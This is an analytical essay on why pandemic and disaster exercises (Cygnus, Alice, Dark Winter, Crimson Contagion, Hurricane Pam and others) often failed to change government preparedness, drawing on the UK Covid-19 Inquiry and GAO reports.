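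Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, argued that detailed economic plans for every contingency would have been impossible with the staff available. Hallett accepted that a prescriptive plan would have had limited use, but she wanted the Treasury and the health department to work out a range of economic options for pandemics of different types and severity. That is a much smaller task, and with those options ministers would at least have known which questions to ask about the cost of a lockdown.

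Hancock considered the failure to plan for stopping the disease a much bigger error than the choice of influenza. He had been responsible for the strategy for about 18 months before the pandemic, so he had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited. Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only half agreed, because a country also needs a plan for when containment fails. But two hypothetical cases support Hancock, and they show how the decisions people consider in a scenario can matter more than the choice of hazard. If the virus of 2020 had been a strain of influenza that spread and killed exactly as Covid-19 did, Britain would have prepared for the right disease, but its ministers would still have had no worked-out option between voluntary advice and a lockdown. And if officials had written a coronavirus scenario but still believed containment was hopeless, they would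 probably have planned for more patients, not for more tests.

Within government, the slogan for the strategy was "ready for flu, ready for anything". According to the document, officials could adapt its plans to an outbreak such as SARS. In 2020 the government virtually abandoned it, and on 23 March ordered people to stay at home. This was partly because the government had prepared for the wrong event, but ministers may also have rejected the strategy because they understood how many deaths it described. Once they were unwilling to accept deaths on that scale, the strategy gave them few other options.

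Regular reviews might have exposed the problem earlier. Nobody updated the strategy in the eight years before the pandemic, although officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh", which the inquiry learned meant only minor changes. Vallance suggested that such documents should carry an expiry date, after which officials must reconsider them from the beginning, and Hallett agrees.

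She recommends that British governments assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases. They should consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to handle its consequences, and take account of what the country can do. For pandemics, she would vary the characteristics of the disease, for example with fatality rates from 0.01% to 10% and beyond, estimate the harm in each case, and set out possible measures with their benefits and side effects. She would also give less weight to likelihood, because unlikely events need planning too. The 2022 risk assessment did include more general pandemic scenarios, but no pandemic has yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

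### Twelve attacks and three natural disasters

American planners used a range of scenarios, but most were terrorist attacks. After the attacks of September 2001, the president's Homeland Security Council drew up 15 national planning scenarios for the Department of Homeland Security. Twelve were attacks, including a nuclear explosion, the release of anthrax and the contamination of food. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined the results in *Homeland Security* (2005).

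Some state and local officials doubted that the scenarios reflected the real risks. The department replied that it had not ranked them by risk, because they were meant to cover the full range of tasks emergency workers might face. The council had left out floods and industrial accidents because it thought responders already had well-tested ways of handling them. The department also wanted to avoid preparing only for likely events, a mistake Hallett criticised in Britain many years later.

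The department then derived more than 1,600 tasks from the scenarios, picked out about 300 critical ones, and grouped these into 36 capabilities. GAO found that 30 of the 36 were useful in both terrorist attacks and other disasters. Search and rescue, for example, is needed after both bombings and earthquakes. The main difference was in prevention, where all the capabilities concerned terrorism.

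*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites the 12 terrorism scenarios as an example of how a poor choice of scenarios skews the resulting list of capabilities. The overlap of 30 capabilities suggests that the list was less skewed than the scenarios. But two disasters can require very different amounts of the same capability. For example, a rescue service that can search a bombed office building may have too few boats for a flooded city.

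The emphasis on terrorism was more obvious in the department's grants. Over four years it awarded $11.3 billion to state and local governments, mainly to prepare for terrorist attacks. State officials and local responders told GAO that this focus was too narrow, and tried to buy equipment that they could also use in ordinary emergencies. GAO interviewed state officials and 69 local departments in ten states not chosen at random, so the complaints may not have been typical. But twelve of the local departments named radiological and biological attacks among the events they were least prepared for, which gives some support to the department's priorities.

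Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005, the same month GAO released its report. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities* (2005) predicted that people would debate for years how much the department's policies had helped or hindered the response. The choice of scenarios can explain only part of what went wrong, because the 15 scenarios included a major hurricane.

### What scenarios do to people's judgement

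Advocates of scenarios claim that they make people more open-minded about the future. Psychologists have found that scenarios can also make one future seem more likely than it is.

Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. In his results, published in 1978, people who had imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who had imagined a Ford victory did, though neither group had received new evidence. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues later told students about a fictional disease spreading on campus. Imagining having the disease made students think they were more likely to catch it if the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were vague and hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. A vivid exercise may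 therefore make officials overestimate a danger, while a confusing one may make them take it less seriously.

Detail causes a similar problem. Every extra detail makes a scenario less probable, because

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

where A and B are any two events. Yet details often make a story easier to believe. In a study that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, but its average estimate was more than three times as high (0.47% against 0.14%). Organisers of an exercise face the same temptation as the people who wrote that question: a specific chain of events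 convinces an audience, even though the real crisis is unlikely to follow it.

Using several scenarios can partly correct for this. Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) includes experiments in which business students estimated uncertain quantities as ranges, which people usually make too narrow. The students tended to widen their ranges after working with scenarios, although this depended on whether they found the scenarios plausible.

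In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis and colleagues instead ran field experiments with practising experts in workshops on transport infrastructure. The experts judged possible investments before and after considering how each would perform in a scenario. Scenarios did not consistently raise or lower their confidence. The experts favoured an investment more if it did well in the scenario and less if it did badly. After working through several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible options.

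If people judge investments by the scenario in front of them, a single scenario may persuade them to buy the wrong thing. A stock of influenza drugs looks excellent in an influenza pandemic and nearly worthless in a coronavirus pandemic, while laboratories that can quickly develop and run new tests are useful in both. Officials who see only the influenza scenario have little reason to choose the laboratories. These experiments measured estimates and preferences in calm conditions, so they are much better evidence of how a scenario might affect what a government buys beforehand than of what a frightened cabinet would do.

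### Senior players who did not change course

In September 1964 the US military held a war game called SIGMA II on the growing conflict in Vietnam. The players were well placed to influence policy. They included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force; and John McNaughton, a senior adviser to the defence secretary. One team made decisions for the United States and another for North Vietnam.

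The players explored what would happen if the United States gradually increased its military pressure on the North. Bombing did not persuade the North Vietnamese team to give up. The team sent more support to the insurgents in the South, and the American team moved closer to a ground war. Six months later, the real U.S. government began sustained bombing of North Vietnam and landed marines at Da Nang. By the end of 1965, it had more than 180,000 troops in South Vietnam, and Hanoi had not given in.

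H. R. McMaster describes the SIGMA II war game in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), his history of how the United States entered the Vietnam War. He argues that President Lyndon Johnson wanted to avoid both withdrawal and all-out war, especially before the November 1964 election. Gradual pressure let him postpone the choice. SIGMA II gave officials reasons to doubt this policy, but did not make either alternative more attractive to him.

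The players also disagreed about what the game meant. LeMay thought that the United States should bomb harder and faster, so evidence against gradual bombing strengthened his view. Civilian officials who feared a war with China could accept the same evidence and reject his remedy. Anyone who disliked the result could also point out that Americans had guessed at North Vietnam's moves. The guesses turned out to be good, but nobody could have known this in 1964, and people remember SIGMA II partly because later events matched it.

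The war game reached the right people but failed to change policy, and American pandemic games had a similar problem. Margaret McCown of the National Defense University spent two years from 2006 running games about a deadly influenza strain for senior people from federal agencies, Congress and the Pentagon. According to Michigan Public's *Years Before The Pandemic, War Games Predicted A 'Global Tempest'*, the players foresaw shortages of ventilators and hospital beds, and recognised that people without sick leave would struggle to stay away from others. As the series went on, they paid more attention to what the country could do if medical treatments failed or came late, a question British planners had hardly touched.

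One participant, Senator Pat Roberts, recognised the seriousness of the coronavirus immediately in 2020. He had chaired the Senate's intelligence committee and repeatedly asked the CIA to give outbreaks a higher priority. "You could never get it in the top 10," he told Michigan Public. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and the threat from terrorist groups took up more of the government's attention, and each new administration brought its own priorities. The games seem to have changed how Roberts and others understood a pandemic, but not the priority the government gave it.

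### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

Dark Winter, a June 2001 exercise at an air force base near Washington, seems to have had more success. Former senator Sam Nunn played a president facing a smallpox attack, and other prominent Americans played his advisers. They had about 12 million doses of vaccine for more than 280 million people, and the disease spread faster than they could contain it. After the exercise, the US government built up its supply of smallpox vaccine. Scientific American also links such exercises to the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which Congress passed in 2006.

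The order of events makes it hard to give Dark Winter most of the credit for the expansion of the smallpox vaccine stockpile. The government had already ordered 40 million doses of a new vaccine in 2000, the year before the exercise. In autumn 2001, after the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that followed, the administration decided to acquire enough vaccine for every American, and in November it ordered another 155 million doses. If Dark Winter alone had been enough, one would expect some sign of a larger order during the summer, although the eleven weeks between the exercise and the attacks were a short time to change a federal budget.

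The attacks do not fully explain the choice of smallpox either. The hijackers had used aircraft, and the letters contained anthrax, which does not normally spread between people. Fear of these attacks could have led the government to spend everything on airport security and antibiotics. But Dark Winter had given officials a detailed picture of a smallpox outbreak and of the shortage of vaccine. Randall Larsen, who helped create the exercise, has described briefing Vice President Dick Cheney on it later that September. Officials also had other reasons to worry about smallpox, including defectors' reports that the Soviet Union had produced it as a weapon. Most plausibly, the attacks created the urgency and the money, and the exercise helped direct some of both towards smallpox. We cannot know how much vaccine the government would have bought without the exercise.

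Many of the best-known players in these exercises had already left high office. In Atlantic Storm, a similar simulation in 2005, they included Madeleine Albright, a former US secretary of state, and Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former head of the World Health Organization. Such people can spare the time, attract publicity and get a meeting with their successors. But the successors still need persuading, which was much easier after 11 September.

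The vaccination campaign that followed had a different audience. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the armed forces would vaccinate about half a million personnel, and he asked a similar number of civilian health workers to volunteer for vaccination so that they could treat the first patients in an attack. By the end of May 2003, the military had vaccinated more than 450,000 people. The civilian programme vaccinated fewer than 40,000 in total, less than a tenth of its target.

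Vaccination was voluntary for nurses and doctors, unlike for soldiers. The vaccine could cause serious illness, and some recipients developed inflammation of the heart. Congress did not create a compensation scheme until April 2003, months after vaccination had begun. Many hospitals declined to take part, and the threat seemed more remote after American troops invaded Iraq and found no smallpox. Leaders had accepted the danger, but the plan also depended on health workers who had not taken part in the exercise and who would bear the risk.

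No attack came, and the scepticism of the health workers who declined the vaccine may have been more reasonable than the government's alarm. Dark Winter's designers assumed that each infected person would pass smallpox to about ten others in the early stages, a rate some epidemiologists considered too high. Together with the experiments on imagined events, this is a reason to worry that a dramatic exercise can persuade leaders to prepare too much for one danger. The vaccine stockpile was still sensible insurance, because the government could keep it without exposing healthy people to the vaccine's side effects.

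### The German report that described a SARS-like pandemic

A foresight report can reach every member of a parliament and still have no real audience. In January 2013 the German government sent the Bundestag its risk analysis for 2012, which included a scenario about an invented virus called Modi-SARS. The Robert Koch Institute, the country's public-health agency, had led the work on it. In the scenario, the virus passes from wild animals to people at markets in Asia, and travellers bring it to Germany before the authorities recognise the danger. It causes three waves of illness over about three years, until a vaccine is available, and kills at least 7.5 million people in Germany.

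The disease in the scenario was far deadlier than Covid-19, killing about one in ten patients, but other parts of the scenario closely resembled the real pandemic. They included school closures, bans on large events and the possibility that manufacturers would not meet the demand for protective equipment. German experts had described a coronavirus on a pandemic scale, which their British counterparts had not done. Both countries still struggled to buy enough masks in the spring of 2020.

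Several features of the report made it easy to put aside. The experts estimated that such a pandemic would happen once in 100 to 1,000 years. They did not present a specific purchase for members of parliament to approve or reject. Much of the responsibility for disaster protection belonged to Germany's 16 states, so a member could agree with the report and reasonably suppose that somebody else would deal with it. The pandemic was also one hazard in a series, since the same report covered a severe flood from melting snow and later analyses covered storms and other dangers.

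Research on warnings of war helps to explain this. *Warning about War* (2020), by Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. Leaders have to notice it, believe it, put it ahead of other business and then decide to act. The researchers found that leaders are more receptive when they already know and trust the person warning them, when the warning fits their existing concerns, and when it includes a feasible course of action. They also caution against the common story of wise experts ignored by foolish politicians, since hindsight makes warnings look better, just as it does exercises.

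By this standard, the German analysis was credible and detailed, but it gave few readers a reason to put pandemics first or a decision that was clearly theirs to make. Senator Roberts had better access and made a clear request, but other threats still took priority. Meyer and his colleagues studied conflicts, in which leaders often have intelligence about a specific enemy. A warning that some pandemic will come eventually may be even harder to act on, because ignoring it in any given week rarely seems dangerous.

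### An audience that left

On 13 January 2017, a week before Donald Trump became president, Obama administration officials held a crisis exercise with his incoming team. About 30 of Trump's representatives attended, including several future members of his cabinet. One of the scenarios was a new influenza virus that spread quickly between countries. The Obama officials warned that the United States might run short of ventilators and antiviral drugs, and stressed the need for a coordinated national response.

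The exercise reached people who were about to govern, which neither Dark Winter nor Atlantic Storm had done to the same extent. But when Politico reported on it in March 2020, about two-thirds of the Trump representatives who had attended were no longer in the administration. A rough calculation shows how quickly an audience disappears at this rate. If one-third remained after 38 months, and people left at a steady pace, the share still in government after *t* years would be

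(1/3)^(t ÷ 3.17).

About 71% of the senior officials who take part in an exercise are still in government after one year, and 50% after two. A government that wanted at least half of its senior team to have rehearsed a pandemic would therefore have to repeat the exercise about every two years, even if nobody forgot anything. The share who are prepared could be lower, because an official who stays in government may move to a post with no role in health. It could be higher if those who leave brief their successors, or if permanent civil servants take part alongside the political appointees.

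Some of the new leaders did get later opportunities. In May 2018 Inglesby and his colleagues held Clade X, an exercise about an engineered respiratory virus, in Washington. At the time, Scientific American reports, the leaders of the White House and Congress had never dealt with a major epidemic. The players found that travel bans failed to stop the virus, because half of those infected had few or no symptoms. Crimson Contagion, a federal influenza exercise, followed in 2019. But according to Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development, biosecurity experts' discussions often focused on vaccines and neglected the "middle game", the months before a vaccine exists when a country has to test people, trace their contacts and care for the sick.

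## Turning findings into people, stocks and powers

An exercise can address the right threat and involve the right people, yet produce only a list of things to do. British officials drew up two such lists in 2016, one after a coronavirus exercise and one after an influenza exercise, and American officials drew up another in 2019. Much of the work on all three lists was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived, for reasons that differed from case to case.

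### Exercise Alice left twelve actions without an owner

In February 2016, health officials in London held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease that had spread in South Korea the year before. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people and checked travellers' temperatures at the border. They debated whether isolation in Britain should be voluntary or compulsory, and whether the authorities could house people in hotels.

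The exercise ended with 12 actions for officials, including developing a test for the virus, planning how to expand testing, writing a briefing paper on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation for different groups of contacts. The health department had commissioned the exercise, so it should have assigned each action to somebody, but Hallett found that it never did. Christopher Wormald, the department's most senior civil servant, told her inquiry that the department had partly carried out some of the actions, but it did not produce the paper on South Korea or the quarantine plan. The department had also set up a separate project on quarantine in East Asia, but put it on hold to free staff for other work.

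In September 2020 the department acknowledged that a fuller understanding of the Asian response might have helped it start building testing systems earlier. This is plausible, but acting on Alice could not have solved the whole problem. Its "large-scale" outbreak had only 50 cases, so officials might have completed every action and still had a service for a few hundred patients. The briefing paper was probably the cheapest of the 12 actions and one of the most valuable, because it would have described a government that expected to stop a coronavirus and was building the laboratories to do it.

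British officials could act on an exercise when the task was small and clear. In March 2015 they tested how hospitals would cope with Ebola and found that the specialist centres could manage one patient but would struggle with several. Soon afterwards the health service started a programme for dangerous infectious diseases, which commissioned four new two-bed treatment centres for airborne infections. The programme had an organisation in charge and something definite to buy. Hallett counts it as a notable success, although the eight beds were meant only for a small outbreak.

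### Exercise Cygnus and the board that stopped meeting

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. More than 950 people took part over three days, in a scenario set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers built it around four simulated meetings of COBR, the British government's crisis centre. They recorded 22 detailed lessons and concluded that the country's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. Hospitals, social care and services for the dead could not expand quickly enough. Officials also tended to rely on their memories of swine flu rather than on the plans.

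In February 2017 Theresa May, then prime minister, told a committee of ministers that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. The committee agreed that officials should consider encouraging people to stay at home if their work was not essential, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. But nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus. The Cabinet Office and the health department then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board to do the work, but its plan of April 2017 left out all three tasks, which were the part of the follow-up most relevant to Covid-19.

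The board soon fell behind on the rest. In August 2017 Hammond, the Cabinet Office's head of emergency planning, warned that the health department had not committed enough people. The board had meant to finish by early 2018, but that April ministers set out another year of work. The board held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019, and did not meet again until 23 January 2020. The committee of ministers that had asked for the board never met after February 2017.

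The closest available count of the board's progress is from June 2020, when 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete. So at most eight (36%) were complete when the virus arrived, unless officials later reopened some. Scotland had done better, with 14 complete when the pandemic struck, but the eight incomplete ones included fitting protective masks to staff and expanding social care.

Such counts give every lesson equal weight. The board had finished a draft emergency bill, which officials adapted into the Coronavirus Act. The Act became law on 25 March 2020, six days after ministers introduced it. Plans for expanding health and social care were among the work still unfinished, and extra nurses and care workers could not be produced that quickly.

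### How much of the delay was due to Brexit

Many witnesses blamed interruptions to pandemic planning on Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for leaving the European Union without a deal. In January 2019 the Cabinet Office's emergency planners paused all but a few essential activities. Northern Ireland stopped revising its guidance on expanding health and social care in a pandemic, and did not resume before Covid-19. Scotland's pandemic board did not meet between November 2018 and June 2019, partly because of no-deal planning.

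Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, argued that Yellowhammer had left Britain "match fit" for the pandemic. The government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff, some of whom could move to the pandemic response. It also had larger stocks of critical medicines and a better understanding of its supply chains. No pandemic exercise had produced comparable capabilities, but Yellowhammer had not given the government a way to test large numbers of people or to support care homes.

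Hallett concluded that the board would have missed its deadline even without Yellowhammer, and the dates support her. The board was short of staff in 2017 and had already missed its first deadline by April 2018. Brexit probably stopped a programme that was already late. Moving staff to Brexit work was an extreme case of a common practice, since the Cabinet Office had moved staff from other work for at least 32 emergencies since 2009. A programme will repeatedly lose the staff it depends on if managers can borrow them for the next emergency.

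### Who heard about the findings

Outside central government, few people could check whether anyone was acting on the exercises. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, the partnerships that prepare for emergencies in each area, took part in Cygnus. All of them were on the report's distribution list, but the Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained a copy only after another body brought legal proceedings in 2020. It learned of Alice only in autumn 2022, through the inquiry. Mark Lloyd, its chief executive, said that knowing about the possible importance of quarantine would have changed local planning.

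Care-home companies could not learn from Cygnus either, even though one of its lessons was that hospitals would need to move patients into social care. The secrecy also did harm inside government. Hancock, as health secretary, heard that a board was working on the findings and "found that reassuring". Hallett argues that publication might have drawn comment and pressure from outside. A councillor or care-home owner who had read the report might have asked Hancock when the board had last met.

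### Crimson Contagion and the lack of time

American officials had much less time between their exercise and the pandemic. From 13 to 16 August 2019 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) held the main part of Crimson Contagion, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, a new strain of bird flu spread from China across the United States. According to a draft of the findings, reported by *The New York Times* in March 2020, 110 million Americans would be infected, 7.7 million would be hospitalized and 586,000 would die. That is about 0.5% of those infected, which is within the range of early estimates for Covid-19.

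HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes gaps in legal authority, money and supplies. Presidential policy allowed HHS to lead the response, but gave it no way to direct other departments. An influenza pandemic did not count as a major disaster under federal law, so FEMA's disaster fund would probably be unavailable. HHS would need more than $10 billion in new money as soon as scientists identified the virus. The country also lacked the factories or raw materials to make enough of almost any medical supply it would need, including masks and syringes. The rest of the world would be short of them too, so the United States could not rely on imports. Most participating states did not understand how the federal government would distribute its stockpile, and they struggled to request supplies.

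HHS officials later said they had been too busy with the pandemic to act on these findings, and FEMA officials said they had run out of time. The first confirmed American case of Covid-19 came 158 days after the exercise ended and six weeks after the date on the report's covering message. Nobody could have built a domestic mask industry in that time, and only Congress could have provided $10 billion.

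Lack of time is a weaker excuse for not acting on the findings that needed less money. Five months was long enough to tell every state which office would handle its requests for supplies. HHS had also known about the leadership problem for years. It designed the Crimson Contagion exercises because swine flu, Ebola and Zika had shown that the country was poorly prepared for emergencies that FEMA did not lead. In March 2020 the White House moved leadership of the response from HHS to FEMA, although the exercise had assumed that FEMA would not lead.

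### Nineteen reports and the same few problems

The wider American record suggests that more time would not have been enough. GAO's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021) identified 74 exercises on biological emergencies between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department or agency. GAO closely studied 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and eight from the real responses to swine flu, Ebola and Zika, and extracted more than 500 findings. Those involving several departments included 70 strengths and 155 weaknesses.

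| What needed improvement | Number of weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Coordinating the response and its supplies | 54 |
| Sharing information | 52 |
| Developing and exercising plans and capabilities | 22 |
| Other | 27 |

The top two categories account for 68% of the weaknesses and appeared in reports throughout the period. The same problems came up when GAO interviewed officials from ten states about the early response to Covid-19. Officials from all ten described trouble with information, and officials from eight described poor coordination between health and emergency agencies.

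GAO used its judgement to choose the reports and favoured exercises involving many agencies. Such exercises are likely to produce complaints about coordination. The auditors did not check whether anyone had acted on the findings, which, like the repeated European recommendations, do not prove that nobody did. Department of Homeland Security officials said preparedness had improved steadily since 2009.

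When GAO asked what agencies had done about the long-standing problems, officials mainly pointed to new plans and strategies, including a biological-incident plan from 2017 and a pandemic plan from 2018. Crimson Contagion then tested both plans, and neither set out how the government would organise itself if HHS was in charge. The agencies had responded to the findings mostly by writing documents, which costs little and requires no new staff or factories.

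Some problems went unnoticed because few exercises included them. Among 28 exercises whose reports listed the capabilities being tested, none listed supply chain security, and only four individual exercises and one series listed logistics. Other lessons may have been lost because agencies could provide detailed documents for only 42 of the 74 exercises. For some of the others, nobody had written a report or nobody could find it. No group regularly compared results across departments to look for common causes, and GAO recommended that the departments start doing so together.

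### Hurricane Pam

The Hurricane Pam exercise, held in Louisiana in July 2004, avoided several of these weaknesses. FEMA funded it, and about 300 federal, state and local officials attended. In the scenario, a slow, powerful hurricane flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. The participants drafted parts of a response plan themselves instead of leaving someone else to write up the lessons. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later.

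Responders used some of what they had planned. Under the Pam plan, boats and helicopters would carry people from flooded houses to the nearest high ground, and universities outside the city would host temporary medical sites. State wildlife officers were out in boats on the day Katrina struck, and medical teams set up a large field hospital at Louisiana State University. In both cases, organisations close to the disaster already had most of the staff and equipment they needed.

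The plan's next stage, taking people from high ground to shelters by bus, failed. Thousands of people waited for days on motorway bridges, at the Superdome and at the convention centre. FEMA did not formally order a large fleet of buses until the early hours of Wednesday 31 August, almost two days after the storm came ashore. The planners had correctly predicted that survivors would need transport, but nobody had arranged contracts that would send buses automatically.

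Pam contributed little to other parts of the response. More than a million people left the region before the storm, many of them on motorways where the state had opened every lane to outbound traffic. Louisiana had improved that system after huge traffic jams during Hurricane Ivan in September 2004. Pam had concentrated on what would happen after landfall and had not produced a plan for keeping order in the city.

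The Senate committee that investigated Katrina found that Louisiana had sought federal help with this kind of planning for about five years before the exercise. Afterwards the money ran short again. FEMA postponed follow-up workshops meant to fill gaps in the plan, and some took place only in the last weeks before Katrina. The plan was still a draft when the storm came. We can't know whether the missing workshops would have produced a bus contract, but transport was one of the subjects the planners still had to settle.

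### Why findings lose out

The people responsible for a finding often change jobs. Wormald took charge of the British health department in May 2016, three months after Exercise Alice, which may partly explain why the actions had no owner. Turnover explains much less about Cygnus, because Wormald and Hammond, who was at the Cabinet Office, were both in post before that exercise and throughout the follow-up. They knew what the board was supposed to do, but it had too few staff.

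A capability's budget can remain tiny even when everyone agrees that the capability is valuable. Scientists can design a study before a pandemic and keep it ready to start at once. The body that funds British health research spends more than £1 billion a year, but from 2009 to January 2020 it committed only about £3.8 million to nine such studies, according to Hallett. She puts the average at £380,000 a year, less than 0.04% of the budget.

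Voters give politicians little reason to spend on preparedness. The best-known evidence for this is Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's 2009 paper. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* compares federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief after a disaster, but not where it had spent more on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, almost 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

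Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. If that is roughly right, voters were failing to reward an excellent investment. A good part of the estimated saving came within the next election cycle, so the usual explanation, that the benefits arrive after the politician has left office, can't be the only one. Voters can also see relief when it arrives as a cheque or a convoy, while a family whose house did not flood may never learn that a federal grant had protected it.

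The $15 figure is an average for American natural disasters, so it can't be applied to a pandemic exercise or a stock of masks. The government also did not distribute preparedness money at random, so counties that received a lot may have differed from others in ways the analysis missed. The finding about votes is easier to generalise because it fits other evidence. State officials told GAO that before Covid-19 some local governments thought biological exercises were a waste of time because they believed the event would never happen. A politician who shares that view, or whose voters do, loses nothing by postponing the work another year.

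### Plans that mainly reassure

Lee Clarke, an American sociologist, offers a harsher explanation of why governments write plans and then neglect the capabilities those plans call for. In *Mission Improbable* (1999) he argues that some plans are "fantasy documents", whose main function is to persuade people that an organisation has a danger under control. Organisations tend to write them when they want to do something risky or have to show that they can protect the public, but nobody has any experience of managing such a disaster.

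One of Clarke's cases is the oil companies' plan for spills in Alaska before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. It described how they would deal with a spill of 200,000 barrels, although nobody had ever recovered most of a spill that large from the open sea. After the accident, the barge meant to carry the equipment was out of service for repairs, and it arrived hours later than planned. Clarke also discusses plans to evacuate American cities before a nuclear war. Officials made these seem feasible by comparing them with evacuations for hurricanes and floods, in which far fewer people move and the destination is not also a target.

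Many of the planners probably believed what they wrote, and Clarke does not claim that they were lying. Their plan replaced a question nobody could answer, whether anyone could do the task at all, with one that sounded manageable, who would do it and in what order. Once the plan existed, regulators could approve it and the public could stop worrying.

Researchers in emergency management reply that this puts too much weight on the document. Ronald Perry and Michael Lindell, for example, argue that planning is a continuing process in which agencies learn what the others can do, and that the written plan is only one product. Even if the plan turns out to be wrong, the people who worked on it may know whom to call. Some evidence supports this. HHS reported that its staff and FEMA's worked closely together during Crimson Contagion. When the pandemic came, the two agencies placed staff in the same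 coordination centre, and homeland security officials told GAO that this was an improvement.

The benefits of working together have limits. In the same exercise, HHS and FEMA used different information systems and both sent briefings to the White House, so people were unsure which version was official. Relationships also disappear when people change jobs, and they cannot make up for missing equipment.

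Clarke's argument also has a weakness. Any plan looks like a fantasy once it has failed, so plans have to be judged before the disaster. It helps to ask whether anyone has done what the plan describes on a similar scale, and whether the plan identifies the people and equipment that will do it. Parts of Hurricane Pam passed this test because the state had boats and crews who knew how to use them, but the British claim to be "ready for anything" did not. Hancock's testimony suggests that a committee can reassure people as effectively as a document can, even after the committee has stopped meeting.

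### The British reforms

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* address most of these causes directly. They call for the four UK governments to hold a joint pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering everything from the first outbreak to several waves over a number of years. After any civil emergency exercise, a government should publish a report within three months and an action plan within six, with the body responsible for each action named. All the reports should go into one online archive.

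Each government should also have a single cabinet-level committee for major emergencies, chaired by its leader or deputy leader. At least every three years, the government should tell its legislature which recommendations it has accepted or rejected, when it will carry out the accepted ones, and what leaving each risk alone would cost. If these rules had applied in 2016, the 12 actions from Alice would have needed named owners by that August, and anyone could have seen that they had none.

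The government has since produced much of what the board left unfinished. The UK government's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), published on 25 March, replaces the 2011 influenza strategy. It sets principles for all four nations and lists improvements for England to complete by 2030. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* describes the main commitments: the UK Health Security Agency will build services for large-scale testing and contact tracing, the government will add to its stocks of protective equipment and testing chemicals, and officials will draft a bill with legal powers for a range of diseases, not only influenza.

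These commitments are more specific than anything that followed Cygnus. The testing service has a named owner, and the strategy has a completion date. The £1 billion is harder to judge, because "health protection" covers vaccines, treatments and disease surveillance as well as testing. Most of the commitments have yet to be fulfilled. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board also had a work plan and a deadline, but its problems became serious in its second year, when other emergencies needed the staff. The new programme will face four years of such competition, and probably a general election, before its own deadline.

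An exercise every three years would be a large improvement on the nine-year gap between Cygnus and its successor, but it would still leave long periods in which few senior people had rehearsed. If participants left government as quickly as Trump's representatives did after the January 2017 exercise, only about 35% would still be there for the next one. British civil servants may stay longer, but ministers often do not, so new ministers would need a shorter rehearsal when they take office.

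Exercise Pegasus, the successor to Cygnus, took place in autumn 2025. The UK government calls it the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history. Every government department, the devolved governments and local resilience forums responded to an invented disease over several weeks. Pegasus involved thousands of people across all regions and nations of the UK, whereas Cygnus had involved only 8 of the 42 forums. Officials used its early findings in the new strategy within months, without waiting for a final report.

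Publication has been slower. If the exercise ended by November 2025, the inquiry's timetable would have required a report by the end of February 2026 and an action plan by the end of May. The UK government instead promised the full report for winter 2026, at least a year after the exercise. As of early October 2026, the report was not yet due and does not appear to have been published. An exercise on this scale may reasonably take more than three months to analyse, but until the report is published, people outside government cannot compare the strategy's commitments with the full list of what went wrong.

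## Recognising the crisis and acting in time

Stocks, staff and plans help only if somebody orders their use in time. How long leaders have to act depends mainly on how fast the harm grows and how late they notice it.

### How fast the window closes

If infections double every *d* days, then after *t* days they have grown by a factor of

2^(t ÷ d).

If cases double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7 ÷ 3), or about five. Two weeks' delay multiplies them by about 25, and three weeks' by 128.

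Leaders also see an epidemic late, because people take time to become ill enough for hospital. Suppose hospitals now admit 125 patients a day, can cope with 4,000 a day, and usually admit people 12 days after infection. If admissions double every three days, they will reach the limit on day 15 (all figures are invented). The people admitted that day will have caught the virus around day 3, so even a measure that stops growth in infections at once has to start within three days.

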